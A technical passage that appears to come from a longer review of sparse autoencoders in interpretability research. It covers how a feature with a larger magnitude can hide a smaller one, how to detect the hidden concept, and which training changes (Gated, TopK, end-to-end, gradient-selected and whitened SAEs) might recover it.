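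The bias doesn't always favour the easier feature. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Image networks without them favoured colour, the easiest feature, but networks with them favoured shape in the same task, although shape was the slowest to learn. In the small network, training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, slightly favoured the hard feature. We therefore can't predict from difficulty alone which concept will have the larger magnitude.

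These studies also show that other methods miss the smaller feature. The first two principal components, the directions with the most variance, separated the activations by the easy feature but hardly at all by the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues compared activation patterns, they found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

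An SAE might do better than either method, because it can have many more latents than there are directions with high variance. The experiments used only regression, principal components and similarity measures, so they didn't test this. The small network wouldn't be a good place to start, because both of its features are present half the time and an SAE might split them, as happened with Pos. A better test would be to train a network on many rare features of varying difficulty, measure the length of each vector, and then train an SAE on the activations.

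### Four known concepts in language models

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for known concepts in the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 training sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on the activations and also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

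For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they found the latent whose activity correlated best with the label. Linear probes trained on the labels did substantially better than any SAE latent. Each probe detected its own concept accurately but did no better than chance on the others, so the concepts were linearly represented and separable.

However, a classifier given all the latents recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the SAEs had retained them. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and adding latents to a classifier brought diminishing returns only after at least ten.

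Over-splitting explains this pattern at least as well as occlusion does, because voice and tense each have only two values, like Pos in the IOI prompts.

The experimenters varied the correlation between concepts, not their magnitudes. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation exceeded about 0.5, so correlation doesn't seem to explain why SAEs did worse than probes below that level.

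Mueller and colleagues also changed the values of individual latents and found that this usually affected several concepts, even when the SAE's training sentences contained no correlations. This shows that the latents affect the model, but not how much the model relies on each concept at the place where the SAE reads it. The ablations of the names in L10H0 did show this.

Their labels would allow an easy first check of whether magnitude matters, without new SAEs. The four concepts have 11 values in total, and averaging the activations for each value would give its vector, as in the supervised dictionary for IOI. If magnitude matters, the values with the shortest vectors should tend to have the worst latents. However, eleven values are too few for a firm conclusion, and they also differ in frequency.

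### Weak features in crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on the activations of two models, usually a base model and a version with further training. Each latent has one value shared by both models but a separate decoder vector for each model. When a latent's decoder vector for the base model is near zero in length, researchers have taken the latent's concept to be new in the further-trained model.

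Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion can be wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With an L1 penalty, a concept present in both models but weaker in the base model can lose its base decoder vector entirely, which they call complete shrinkage.

The λ/2 threshold derived earlier for a single feature shows how it happens. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length $m_b$ in the base model and $m_c$ in the chat model, and its latent writes lengths $x$ and $y$. The crosscoder's penalty multiplies the latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so the loss is

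$$(m_b - x)^2 + \lambda x + (m_c - y)^2 + \lambda y .$$

Each model has its own part of this sum, so the threshold applies to each separately. With λ = 1, $m_c = 2$ and $m_b = 0.4$, the latent contributes 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although the base model also represents it, at a fifth of the strength.

This resembles occlusion, but the larger vector doesn't remove the smaller one, since the base part would be zero whatever the length of the chat vector. If both lengths were 0.4, the crosscoder wouldn't use the latent at all. The stronger version in the chat model only keeps the latent in use, so researchers can see that its base half is missing. In L10H0, by contrast, the two vectors belong to different concepts, and the threshold doesn't explain the missing S names.

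To test whether shrinkage happens in practice, Minder and colleagues divided the amount of a supposedly chat-only concept left in the crosscoder's error term for the base model by the amount left in the error term for the chat model. In the simplified calculation, this ratio is $2m_b/\lambda$ for a concept below the threshold in the base model only. It is 0 if the base model lacks the concept, 0.8 in the example, and 1 if the concept is above the threshold in both models. In the crosscoder with an L1 penalty, the ratios for chat-only latents reached about 0.5, so some of these concepts were present in the base model.

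Many chat-only latents had another problem, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. The crosscoder also reconstructed the concept in the base model, but with other latents, so the concept looked new in the chat model even though nothing was missing from the reconstruction. In some cases, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had exactly the same direction. Two such latents can have the same L1 loss as one shared latent.

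A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty, with the same average number of active latents, had almost none of either problem. This suggests that the L1 penalty causes both. But BatchTopK also makes latents compete for a limited number of active slots, which discourages duplicates, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the penalty's effect.

The crosscoder results are evidence from a real language model that an SAE-like method can leave out a concept just because it is weakly present. They don't show that the base model uses the weaker version. Minder and colleagues' causal tests measured how well chat-only latents account for the difference between the two models' predictions, and a concept could pass those tests even if its weak version had no effect in the base model.

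### Repeating the magnitude test

None of these studies repeats the magnitude test (changing the length of one known concept and retraining the SAE) on a current language model. The newest language models they use, such as Gemma 2, date from 2024. The evidence that a larger concept hides a smaller one in a language model still comes from a single attention head in GPT-2 Small.

Researchers could test for occlusion again without another circuit as well studied as IOI. In their conference version, Makelov and colleagues also apply their evaluation to a second task, and they point out that evaluating only a few attributes at a few places in a model takes much less work. To test for occlusion, researchers would only need to find one place where the model uses two independent attributes whose vectors differ in length.

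However, if editing the SAE's latents changed the model's behaviour less than editing with supervised vectors, that alone wouldn't be evidence of occlusion, because absorption and over-splitting could have the same effect. The experimenters would still need the magnitude test. With many such pairs of attributes, they could plot the difference in F1 against the ratio of the lengths, where L10H0 provides only one point.

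## How can an occluded concept be detected?

If every latent has a low F1 score for a concept, the SAE may have missed it. It's also possible that the concept is not in the activation, that the model does not use it there, or that several latents represent it together. A sequence of tests can distinguish these cases. The running example is the concept "John is the repeated name (S)" in the query of L10H0, where the vector for Mary as the answer (IO) is slightly longer than the one for John.

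### Presence and use

We should first check, without using the SAE, that the concept is linearly present. John's vector in the supervised dictionary comes from a finite average, so it is never exactly zero, and we have to compare its length with the noise. With about 93 prompts per name and IO vectors of length 2.6, the IO names add noise of length about 2.6/√93, or 0.27, to each average. An S vector of length 2.3 is far longer than that. We can also measure the noise directly by repeating the calculation with shuffled labels.

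Averaging works less well when attributes are correlated. In ordinary text, the average for "legal" would also contain part of the vector for "formal", because legal texts are usually formal. For such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares regression that fits the vectors of all attributes together.

A linear probe trained to detect John provides a second check, and its F1 on new prompts is a rough ceiling for the latents.

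Next, we have to show that the model uses the concept. Ablating S in L10H0 changes the logit difference by about 0.5. We can also replace John's vector with Tom's,

$$q_{\text{edit}} = q - u_{\mathrm{S=John}} + u_{\mathrm{S=Tom}},$$

and compare the effect with that of patching in the query from a real prompt about Tom. If the two effects match, the supervised vectors contain what the model uses.

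These checks don't require a fully traced circuit. Makelov and colleagues ran them on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and ends with "So [name] really loved both". At the last token, they replaced the activation with one from a prompt with a different animal. The new animal then had the highest score of the six possible animals in 77% of cases, while accuracy for the sport changed by at most two percentage points. Editing with the supervised animal vectors gave 73%, nearly as high as replacing the whole activation.

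### Searching all latents for a match

The next step is to compute the F1 score of every latent, including those whose decoder vectors don't resemble the concept's. Makelov and colleagues scored latents against single values, such as "John is repeated", and against intersections, such as "John is repeated and comes first". They also scored each latent against unions. To do this, they sorted the names by the latent's F1 score for each name, then scored it against the top name, the top two, and so on up to ten.

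A latent that fires for John, Tom and two other names has an F1 of only 0.4 for each name but 1 for their union, S. The SAE has therefore learned something about S, although this latent can't distinguish John from Tom.

A search limited to small unions can miss latents for larger groups. In an SAE for the output of the name mover L9H9, Makelov and colleagues found a latent for 23 names, many beginning with E, with an F1 of 0.86. Even a perfect latent for 23 equally common names would score about 0.61 against a union of ten of them. A wider search also produces more matches by chance, so the final score should come from prompts that the search didn't use.

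If no single latent matches John, a classifier trained on all the latent values can show whether the latents together identify that name. Mueller and colleagues used this method for voice, tense and other concepts. We also need to run the same search for the IO name, since a failure on both names would not be occlusion.

### Editing a concept without interpreting the latents

F1 depends on the interpretations a researcher thinks to try. The editing test of Makelov and colleagues avoids this by measuring whether editing a few latents can change the concept, whatever those latents mean.

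Take a source prompt in which John is the repeated name and a target prompt that is identical except that Tom replaces John. Let $a_s$ and $a_t$ be their activations, and $L_s$ and $L_t$ the sets of latents active on each. We look for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, at most $k$ in total, that bring the source activation as close as possible to the target:

$$\min_{\substack{R\subset L_s,\; A\subset L_t\\ |R\cup A|\le k}}\;\Big\lVert\, a_s-\sum_{i\in R} f_i(a_s)\,d_i+\sum_{i\in A} f_i(a_t)\,d_i-a_t \Big\rVert .$$

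The search starts from the real activation $a_s$ rather than its reconstruction, so the edit leaves the error term unchanged. It uses the target activation to select latents, which can differ for each prompt. This makes the test easier for the SAE to pass, so a failure is more informative than a success.

In the two-dimensional example, Mary contributes (3, 0), John (0, 2) and Tom (1.2, 1.6). The source is (3, 2), the target is (4.2, 1.6), and the distance between them is 1.26. If each name has its own latent, removing John's and adding Tom's reduces the distance to zero. If the SAE has a latent only for Mary, the same latent is active on both prompts and no edit reduces the distance. The same is true if John and Tom share one latent.

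Finding the best sets is computationally hard in general, because the subset-sum problem reduces to it and has no known fast general algorithm. Makelov and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which builds the edit one choice at a time instead of comparing all combinations.

Greedy search can miss a good edit when the vectors are similar. In the example, removing John's vector or adding Tom's increases the distance from 1.26 to 2 if done alone, but doing both reduces it. This happens whenever the two names' vectors have equal length and a cosine above 0.5. For $k = 2$, we can avoid the problem by trying every combination, since there are fewer than 1,300 with 25 latents active on each prompt.

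An edit has to change the model's behaviour as well as get close to the target. Makelov and colleagues measure edit accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model predicts the same next word after the edit as after patching in $a_t$. They compare this with the accuracy of the supervised edit and of making no edit. The supervised edit replaces one vector with another, which counts as two changes, so $k = 2$ is the fairest comparison.

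### Edits that overwrite everything

An SAE can pass this test without separating the concepts at all. If it has a latent for every pair of names, removing "Mary and John" and adding "Mary and Tom" produces exactly the right activation, but the edit has replaced Mary's vector along with John's. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues give each active latent a weight, its share of the reconstruction:

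$$\text{weight}(i)=\frac{(f_i d_i)\cdot(\hat a-b_{dec})}{\lVert \hat a-b_{dec}\rVert^2}.$$

The weights of all active latents sum to 1. A weight can be negative when its latent's vector points against the rest of the reconstruction. In SAEs trained on IOI prompts, 31% of the weights were negative, but these averaged only −0.002, so we can still read the total as a share.

With separate latents and no offsets, John's weight in the example is (0, 2)·(3, 2)/13 = 4/13, or 0.31. Removing the pair latent removes a weight of 1. To compare such edits with the supervised one, Makelov and colleagues rescale the removed weight $w$ as

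$$\frac{w-w_{\text{sup}}}{1-w_{\text{sup}}},$$

where $w_{\text{sup}}$ is the weight that the supervised edit removes. A score of 0 means that the SAE edit removes as much as the supervised edit, and a score of 1 means that it removes everything. A successful edit with a score near 1 is no evidence of a separate representation of S.

### Edits of the repeated name

This test provides little information about S at most places in the IOI circuit. Changing the repeated name from John to Tom leaves Mary as the right answer, so the model often makes the same prediction with or without the edit. Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between no edit and the supervised edit was often within the margin of error.

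The exception was the queries of the name movers, where they write that the results "indicate failure of the SAE features". The SAEs were trained on IOI prompts with an L1 penalty, and the edits changed two, four or six latents. The supervised edits worked, so suitable vectors exist, but editing the SAE's latents could not reproduce their effect.

This agrees with the low F1 scores for S in L10H0, but it doesn't directly test occlusion there. The experimenters edited the queries of all the name movers and their backup heads together, and they report finding IO only in L10H0's query. They edited IO in these heads' outputs but not in their queries, so we can't compare the larger and smaller concepts at the same place. A better test would edit IO and S separately in L10H0 alone and measure how much of the patch's effect on the logit difference each edit reproduces. Unlike edit accuracy, this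 measure would detect a change of 0.5 in the logit difference that doesn't change the top prediction.

Some of the difficulty may come from the SAEs in general. The same SAEs could edit Pos but could only slightly edit IO. Gated and TopK SAEs did much better and were competitive with the supervised vectors at $k = 2$, but the published comparison covers only IO and Pos.

A control experiment shows that the test can distinguish useful latents from arbitrary ones. SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values performed much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on IOI prompts. SAEs trained on web text did about as badly as the random ones and often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect.

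Results on other tasks differ. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as patching 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. In the children's-story task, exchanging up to eight latents didn't reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors. The activation edited in that task represents both the animal and the sport, so occlusion is possible, but Makelov and colleagues don't compare the lengths of the animal and sport vectors.

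Researchers who edit several heads should compute all the edits in advance and apply them together, because an edit in layer 9 also changes the activations in layer 10, where applying the planned edit again may be wrong. Makelov and colleagues observed this problem with the name movers in those two layers.

### Running the model without the reconstruction or the error term

If editing fails, the concept may be in the error term. One way to find out is to run the model on the reconstruction alone. Writing LD for the average logit difference, the sufficiency score is

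$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}(\hat a)}{\mathrm{LD}(a)}.$$

The reverse test removes what the SAE has reconstructed and keeps the error term, added to the average activation $\bar a$. If the error term contains nothing useful for the task, the result should be the same as for mean ablation. The necessity score measures how close it is:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{\big|\mathrm{LD}(\bar a+a-\hat a)-\mathrm{LD}(\bar a)\big|}{\big|\mathrm{LD}(a)-\mathrm{LD}(\bar a)\big|}.$$

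Both scores are best at 1. To see how a missing name would affect them, suppose that in L10H0 S raises the logit difference by 0.5, IO lowers it by 0.5, and Pos raises it by 1. The value for Pos is invented, and the example assumes that the effects are additive. The logit difference is 3.3 with the normal query and 2.3 with the average query.

| What the reconstruction leaves out | LD, reconstruction alone | LD, average plus error term | Sufficiency | Necessity |
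|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| S and IO | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Necessity is more sensitive than sufficiency to the loss of S because its denominator is the effect of this one query rather than the model's whole logit difference. But if the SAE misses both names, their effects cancel and both scores are perfect, so a good score doesn't show that the reconstruction contains every concept.

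Makelov and colleagues applied these tests to whole groups of heads to get a larger effect, so the published scores don't isolate L10H0. In the conference version, they describe the SAEs trained on IOI prompts as good on both scores but poor at controlling the model, and those trained on web text as poor on both scores.

### Looking for the concept in the error term

We can find out whether S in particular is missing by training one probe for the repeated name on the error term and another on the reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues did not train either probe.

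A successful probe on the error term would not be enough to show occlusion. Even if John has a perfect latent, shrinkage leaves some of his vector in the error term (a length of about 0.5 at λ = 1), and a probe might detect John from that alone.

We should therefore measure how much of the concept is in the error term. Since every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error term, the supervised vector for John also splits into two parts. Let $r_{\mathrm{John}}$ be the part we get by averaging the error terms of all prompts that repeat John and subtracting the average error term of all prompts. The share of the difference between John and Tom that the SAE leaves out is

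$$\rho=\frac{(r_{\mathrm{John}}-r_{\mathrm{Tom}})\cdot(u_{\mathrm{John}}-u_{\mathrm{Tom}})}{\lVert u_{\mathrm{John}}-u_{\mathrm{Tom}}\rVert^2}.$$

If both names have clean latents and perpendicular vectors of length 2.3, ρ is about 0.5/2.3, or 0.22. It is also about 0.22 if four latents each write John's vector for a quarter of the possible answers, although none of them would pass the F1 test. If the SAE has no latents for the two names, ρ is 1.

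The formula uses the difference between two names because a shared latent can reconstruct most of each name without distinguishing them. In the two-dimensional example, a latent halfway between John and Tom reconstructs both as (0.6, 1.8). The error term then contains only 10% of John's vector, but ρ is 1 because the reconstruction omits everything that distinguishes John from Tom. The search over unions would find this shared latent, distinguishing this case from one with no latent at all.

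These measurements don't show that the model uses what is in the error term. To test that, we can combine the reconstruction from the John prompt with the error term from the Tom prompt:

$$a_{\text{swap}}=\hat a_s+(a_t-\hat a_t).$$

If this changes the logit difference nearly as much as patching in all of $a_t$, the information about S that the model uses is in the error term. If John and Tom have clean latents, the effect should be small.

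### Testing latents on new examples

Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. This reveals a lot about the latent's precision but little about its recall. For example, if a latent fires for John only when the answer is one of 54 names, the texts they read would all be John prompts, even though the latent misses three quarters of John prompts.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for this that needs no description of the latent. A language model is given 15 short texts on which the latent fires and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. For the latent in the example, sensitivity should be about 0.25 if the new texts repeat John but don't follow the restriction on the answers. If they also follow the restriction, sensitivity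 could be 1.

One test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the generated texts matched the concept, human raters compared 62 of the failures with the original examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They judged 79% of the generated texts and 83% of real examples indistinguishable from the originals.

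Ten texts per latent give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.16 for a latent that fires on half of all suitable texts. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents that fired too rarely or failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in SAEs of this size.

Low sensitivity doesn't identify its own cause. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, which we would expect from absorption. The test also starts from existing latents, so it can't detect a concept that has no latent. If we already suspect that a concept is occluded, it's better to generate examples of that concept and check all latents on them. For IOI, this only requires new sentence templates with John as the repeated name.

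### Repeating the search

One SAE may miss a name by chance, so we should train several with different random seeds. Makelov and colleagues report a seed comparison only for the Pos latents.

For S, it would be useful to know whether the same names get latents in each training run. Suppose two SAEs each have latents for 22 of the 216 names. If those names were random, we would expect the two sets to share only two or three. A much larger overlap would mean that some names are easier to learn, perhaps because their vectors are longer or less similar to the others. An overlap near chance would suggest that the randomness of training determines which names get latents, and combining several SAEs might then recover many more names.

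### Interpreting the results

The table below shows the typical results for each diagnosis. Real cases can fall between the rows.

| Diagnosis | Probe on the activation | Patching the concept | Best F1 of one latent | Editing through latents | Share in the error term (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | At chance | No effect | Low | No effect to reproduce | Not meaningful |
| Present but unused | Accurate | No effect | High or low | No effect to reproduce | High or low |
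| Spread over several latents | Accurate | Changes the output | Low | Works with a larger $k$, without overwriting other concepts | Low |
| Occluded and left in the error term | Accurate | Changes the output | Low, but high for a larger concept | Fails, but works for the larger concept | Near 1 |

If the probe performs at chance but patching changes the output, the model may represent the concept in a way that no linear probe can detect. An SAE with a linear encoder may then be unsuitable.

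A concept can also be both spread over several latents and occluded, if a larger concept in the same activation has its own clean latents. Researchers can still read or edit a spread concept through a group of latents, so the difference matters in practice. For S in L10H0, the first three results fit either of the last two rows. The failed edits are evidence for the error term, but they come from a whole group of heads, and ρ is unknown. Even a clear match with the last row wouldn't show that magnitude is the cause.

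### Concepts that nobody suspects

Most of these tests need labels, so they can find only concepts that somebody already suspects. Makelov and colleagues count the work of choosing good attributes as a limitation of their method. For open-ended tasks, they suggest starting from automatically generated collections of concept vectors, which would at least let researchers test many candidates at once.

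The sufficiency and necessity scores don't depend on a choice of concepts, so we could compute them on ordinary text at every place in the model that has an SAE, using the model's prediction loss instead of the logit difference. A poor score would show that the reconstruction leaves out something the model uses, but it wouldn't identify what was left out.

Swapping error terms between many pairs of prompts could help identify an occluded concept. We could sort the pairs by how much the output changes, then look for what the two prompts in each pair usually differ in when the change is largest. If it is the repeated name, S becomes a candidate for the labelled tests.

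This is harder when the error term contains small parts of many concepts. With λ = 1, the penalty shrinks the value of each active latent by 0.5, so 20 active latents with perpendicular vectors leave a combined error of length 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2, which is almost as long as John's whole vector. Refitting the values of the active latents without the penalty would remove most of this shrinkage before the swap. But it would still be easy to miss a concept that is rare in the chosen prompts, or one whose effect on the output is canceled by another missing concept.

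## Which changes to training bring the smaller feature back?

So far, only subtracting the IO vectors from the query has greatly raised the share of S names with a latent in L10H0. This requires labels and deletes the larger concept, so it isn't a practical remedy. Someone training an SAE can instead change how the SAE limits its active latents, how the loss measures error, which activations the SAE trains on, or how the SAE arranges and computes its latents. Researchers have developed methods of all these kinds, mostly to improve SAEs in general. No published result seems to show that any of them recovers the missing S names.

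### Other ways to limit the active latents

A Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes two numbers for each latent. One of them, the gate, determines whether the latent fires, and the other determines its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so the latent's value no longer shrinks. The loss also includes the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the gate values alone. For an isolated feature of magnitude $m$ above the threshold, a latent then reduces the loss each time it fires by

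$$m^2 + \left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The first term is the saving in a TopK SAE, and the second is the saving in an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty. The table shows the ratio of the saving from a latent for the larger feature to the saving from a latent for the smaller one, for magnitudes of 2.6 and 2.3.

| SAE type | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.36 | 4.00 |
| Gated | 1.31 | 1.32 |
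| TopK (no λ) | 1.28 | 1.28 |

With both newer types, a strong penalty no longer widens the gap, but the larger feature keeps an advantage of about 30%. Gated SAEs still favour pair latents because their penalty applies to the sum of the gates, while TopK SAEs that can activate a separate latent for each name don't. If pair latents hide S, TopK SAEs should find more S names than Gated SAEs.

Makelov and colleagues trained all three types on IOI prompts with the same learning rate and schedule. In the editing test, Gated and especially TopK SAEs performed almost as well as the supervised vectors when the search could use any active latent. They compared less well with them when the experimenters picked latents by their F1 score for the value being edited, so some of their success came from latents that don't match a single name or order.

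Neither this comparison nor the L10H0 grid shows whether S came back. The comparison covers edits of IO in the name movers' outputs and edits of Pos at five groups of places, but no edits of S, and the grid covers only L1 SAEs. Makelov and colleagues also applied linear probes for all three attributes to activations they had edited through TopK latents, and averaged the accuracies over groups of heads. But if an edit changes only IO or Pos, a probe can still recover S from the parts of the activation that the edit didn't change, including the error term.

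To produce the missing count, someone with the Gated and TopK SAEs for L10H0 would only need to compute F1 scores for the 216 S names. Those SAEs already exist, because editing Pos in the name movers' queries required them.

One result for TopK is discouraging. In the children's-story task, editing up to eight latents in TopK SAEs with 32 or 64 active latents fell short of the supervised vectors. These SAEs were trained on general story text rather than task prompts, which may also explain the shortfall.

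### Weighting errors by their effect

All three types measure the error by its length. Suppose instead that the loss multiplies the squared error along a feature by a weight $w$, which is large if errors there change the model's output a lot. For an isolated feature, the loss becomes

$$w(m-f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The best latent value is $f = m - \lambda/(2w)$, where the loss is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/(4w)$. Without the latent, the loss would be $wm^2$. The saving is therefore

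$$wm^2 - \lambda m + \frac{\lambda^2}{4w} = w\left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2w}\right)^2 .$$

A higher weight increases the saving directly and also lowers the threshold for a useful latent from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda/(2w)$. At $\lambda = 1$, a feature with $m = 2$ and $w = 1$ saves 2.25, while one with $m = 1$ and $w = 4$ saves 3.06. With a weight of 1, the shorter feature would save only 0.25.

In L10H0, the weights would have less to correct, since the two names affect the output about equally. If $wm^2$ measures the squared effect of leaving a name out, it is the same for both names, so the weight for S must be $(2.6/2.3)^2$, or 1.28, times the weight for IO. With λ = 1 and a weight of 1 for IO, a latent for IO saves 4.41 and one for S saves 4.66, which gives the smaller feature a slight advantage.

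This calculation treats the errors in the two names as separate, but their effects on the output may cancel, as they did in the example for the sufficiency and necessity scores. An SAE trained only to preserve the logit difference could avoid the penalty for both names by learning neither. This can't happen with squared error, because errors along perpendicular vectors can't cancel.

### End-to-end SAEs

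Researchers don't have to choose the weights by hand. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model on it, and trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. Their loss keeps the L1 penalty but replaces the squared error with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the output, so it acts roughly like a weighted squared error whose weights vary from prompt to prompt.

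A second version also penalises squared error in the activations of all later layers, so that the model reaches its prediction in much the same way as before. Braun and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before layer 6. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of web text. The table compares three SAEs that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

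| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to reach the same prediction loss. With the same number of active latents, both new versions raised the prediction loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE. Training the ordinary SAE on twice as much data, or with 76,800 latents, didn't noticeably improve it.

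An SAE could achieve these gains just by dropping large features that hardly affect the output, without learning any more small ones. Braun and colleagues found one such feature, a direction that the ordinary SAE reconstructed faithfully and the version with later layers did not. Their comparisons don't include known concepts of different magnitudes, so they provide no direct evidence about occlusion.

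The version that doesn't penalise errors in later layers also caused much larger errors in all of those layers. The predictions stayed similar, so the model must have reached them in a different way. With this version, SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents. A latent from such an SAE might influence the output without corresponding to any feature that the model normally uses. Penalising errors in later layers largely removed both problems. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

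Another reason to prefer the version with later layers for L10H0 is that its additional error terms could measure an error that the logit difference might not show. If the reconstruction contained neither name, the effects on the logit difference might cancel, but the head should attend more to both names in the prompt, which would change its output.

### Selecting latents by gradient

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) were concerned that SAEs neglect features with small activation values but a strong influence on the output, a problem close to occlusion. They found that in GPT-2 Small, the length of a change to an activation correlated only weakly with the resulting change in prediction loss. Changes of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. An estimate based on the gradient, which measures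 how fast the loss changes along each direction, predicted the effect of small and moderate changes much better than length did.

Their gradient SAE keeps the squared error but changes which latents stay active. An ordinary TopK SAE ranks latents by their value $z_j$ before selection. A gradient SAE ranks them by

$$z_j\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_j\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}|\big),$$

where $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. Multiplying $z_j$ by the gradient term gives an estimate of how much the prediction loss would change if the latent switched off. The constant β, which Olmo and colleagues set to 100,000, determines how much this estimate counts. The selected latents keep their original values.

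Suppose the SAE has latents for Mary and John with values 2.6 and 2.3, but only one can stay active. Ordinary TopK selects Mary's. With a large β, a gradient SAE selects John's if the prediction loss is more than 1.13 times as sensitive along his direction as along hers. In L10H0, the two names have about equal effects, so the ranking would be close to a tie.

Selection also influences what the SAE learns, because only the selected latents receive training updates. But the objective still favors keeping Mary, whichever name affects the model more, because keeping Mary gives a lower squared error.

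Olmo and colleagues tested the method on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% in a TopK SAE. The gradient SAE had about the same reconstruction error and increased prediction loss slightly less. They also added latents' decoder vectors to activations and measured the probability of the words most closely associated with each vector. This probability rose on average more than five times as much for the gradient SAE as for the TopK SAE.

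The most influential latents of the two SAEs were similar, and the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents had almost no effect. Latents for small but important features might have replaced the ineffective ones, which is what a remedy for occlusion should achieve. But the average would also rise if the method only removed ineffective latents.

The same paper reports that the latents of end-to-end SAEs appear to influence the output less than those of standard SAEs. Olmo and colleagues cite Lee and Heimersheim's possible explanation that end-to-end training exploits regions where the model's activations don't normally lie. No later study seems to have tested end-to-end or gradient SAEs for occlusion.

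### Rescaling the activations

Whitening rotates and stretches activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 2) are each present on half the prompts, independently. The standard deviations along the two coordinates are then 1.5 and 1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives both vectors a length of 2, so neither has an advantage.

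This works only if the loss also measures the error in the whitened space. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, apply the sparsity penalty in that space but convert the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error. Let $s$ be the standard deviation along a feature's direction. If the decoder vectors have length 1 in the whitened space, a latent with value $f$ writes a vector of length $sf$ on the original scale. The loss and the saving are

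$$(m - sf)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2s}\right)^2 .$$

A smaller standard deviation thus raises the effective penalty. At λ = 1, the two features in the example save 7.11 and 2.25, a ratio of 3.2. Without whitening, they would save 6.25 and 2.25, a ratio of 2.8. By this calculation, the published version slightly increases the larger feature's advantage, so any benefit to the smaller one would have to come from easier training.

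Measuring the error in the whitened space would make the two savings equal, but it would also amplify noise. A direction that contains only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would count as much as the direction of a real feature. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that even their version may use some of its capacity on noisy directions, which could explain why its reconstructions are worse.

Either version may help little with L10H0, because whitening rescales directions rather than concepts. In the artificial data that Makelov and colleagues built with random vectors, the longer and shorter groups both spread over all 64 dimensions, so the variance is already similar in every direction and whitening would barely change the ratio of their lengths. In the real query, whitening could help if the IO vectors vary mostly along directions that the S vectors don't use.

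Whitening does improve some general measures of SAE quality. Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, and scored them on SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests. Of the three interpretability scores, sparse probing is the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent, averaged over 35 tasks. The other two measure the effects of ablating a few latents: one measures how well this removes an unwanted correlation, and the other how well it affects one class without affecting others.

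| Measure | L1 | L1, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting one class only | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening changed the TopK SAEs' two ablation scores by no more than chance could explain, and the whitened L1 SAEs still scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs. Much of the L1 SAEs' improvement on these scores may therefore only make up for weaknesses of L1 training. Sparse probing scores improved for both types. This measure is the most relevant to occlusion, since an occluded concept would have no single latent that detects it well. But absorption and over-splitting would also lower the sparse probing score, and none of the measures relates a concept's score to its magnitude.

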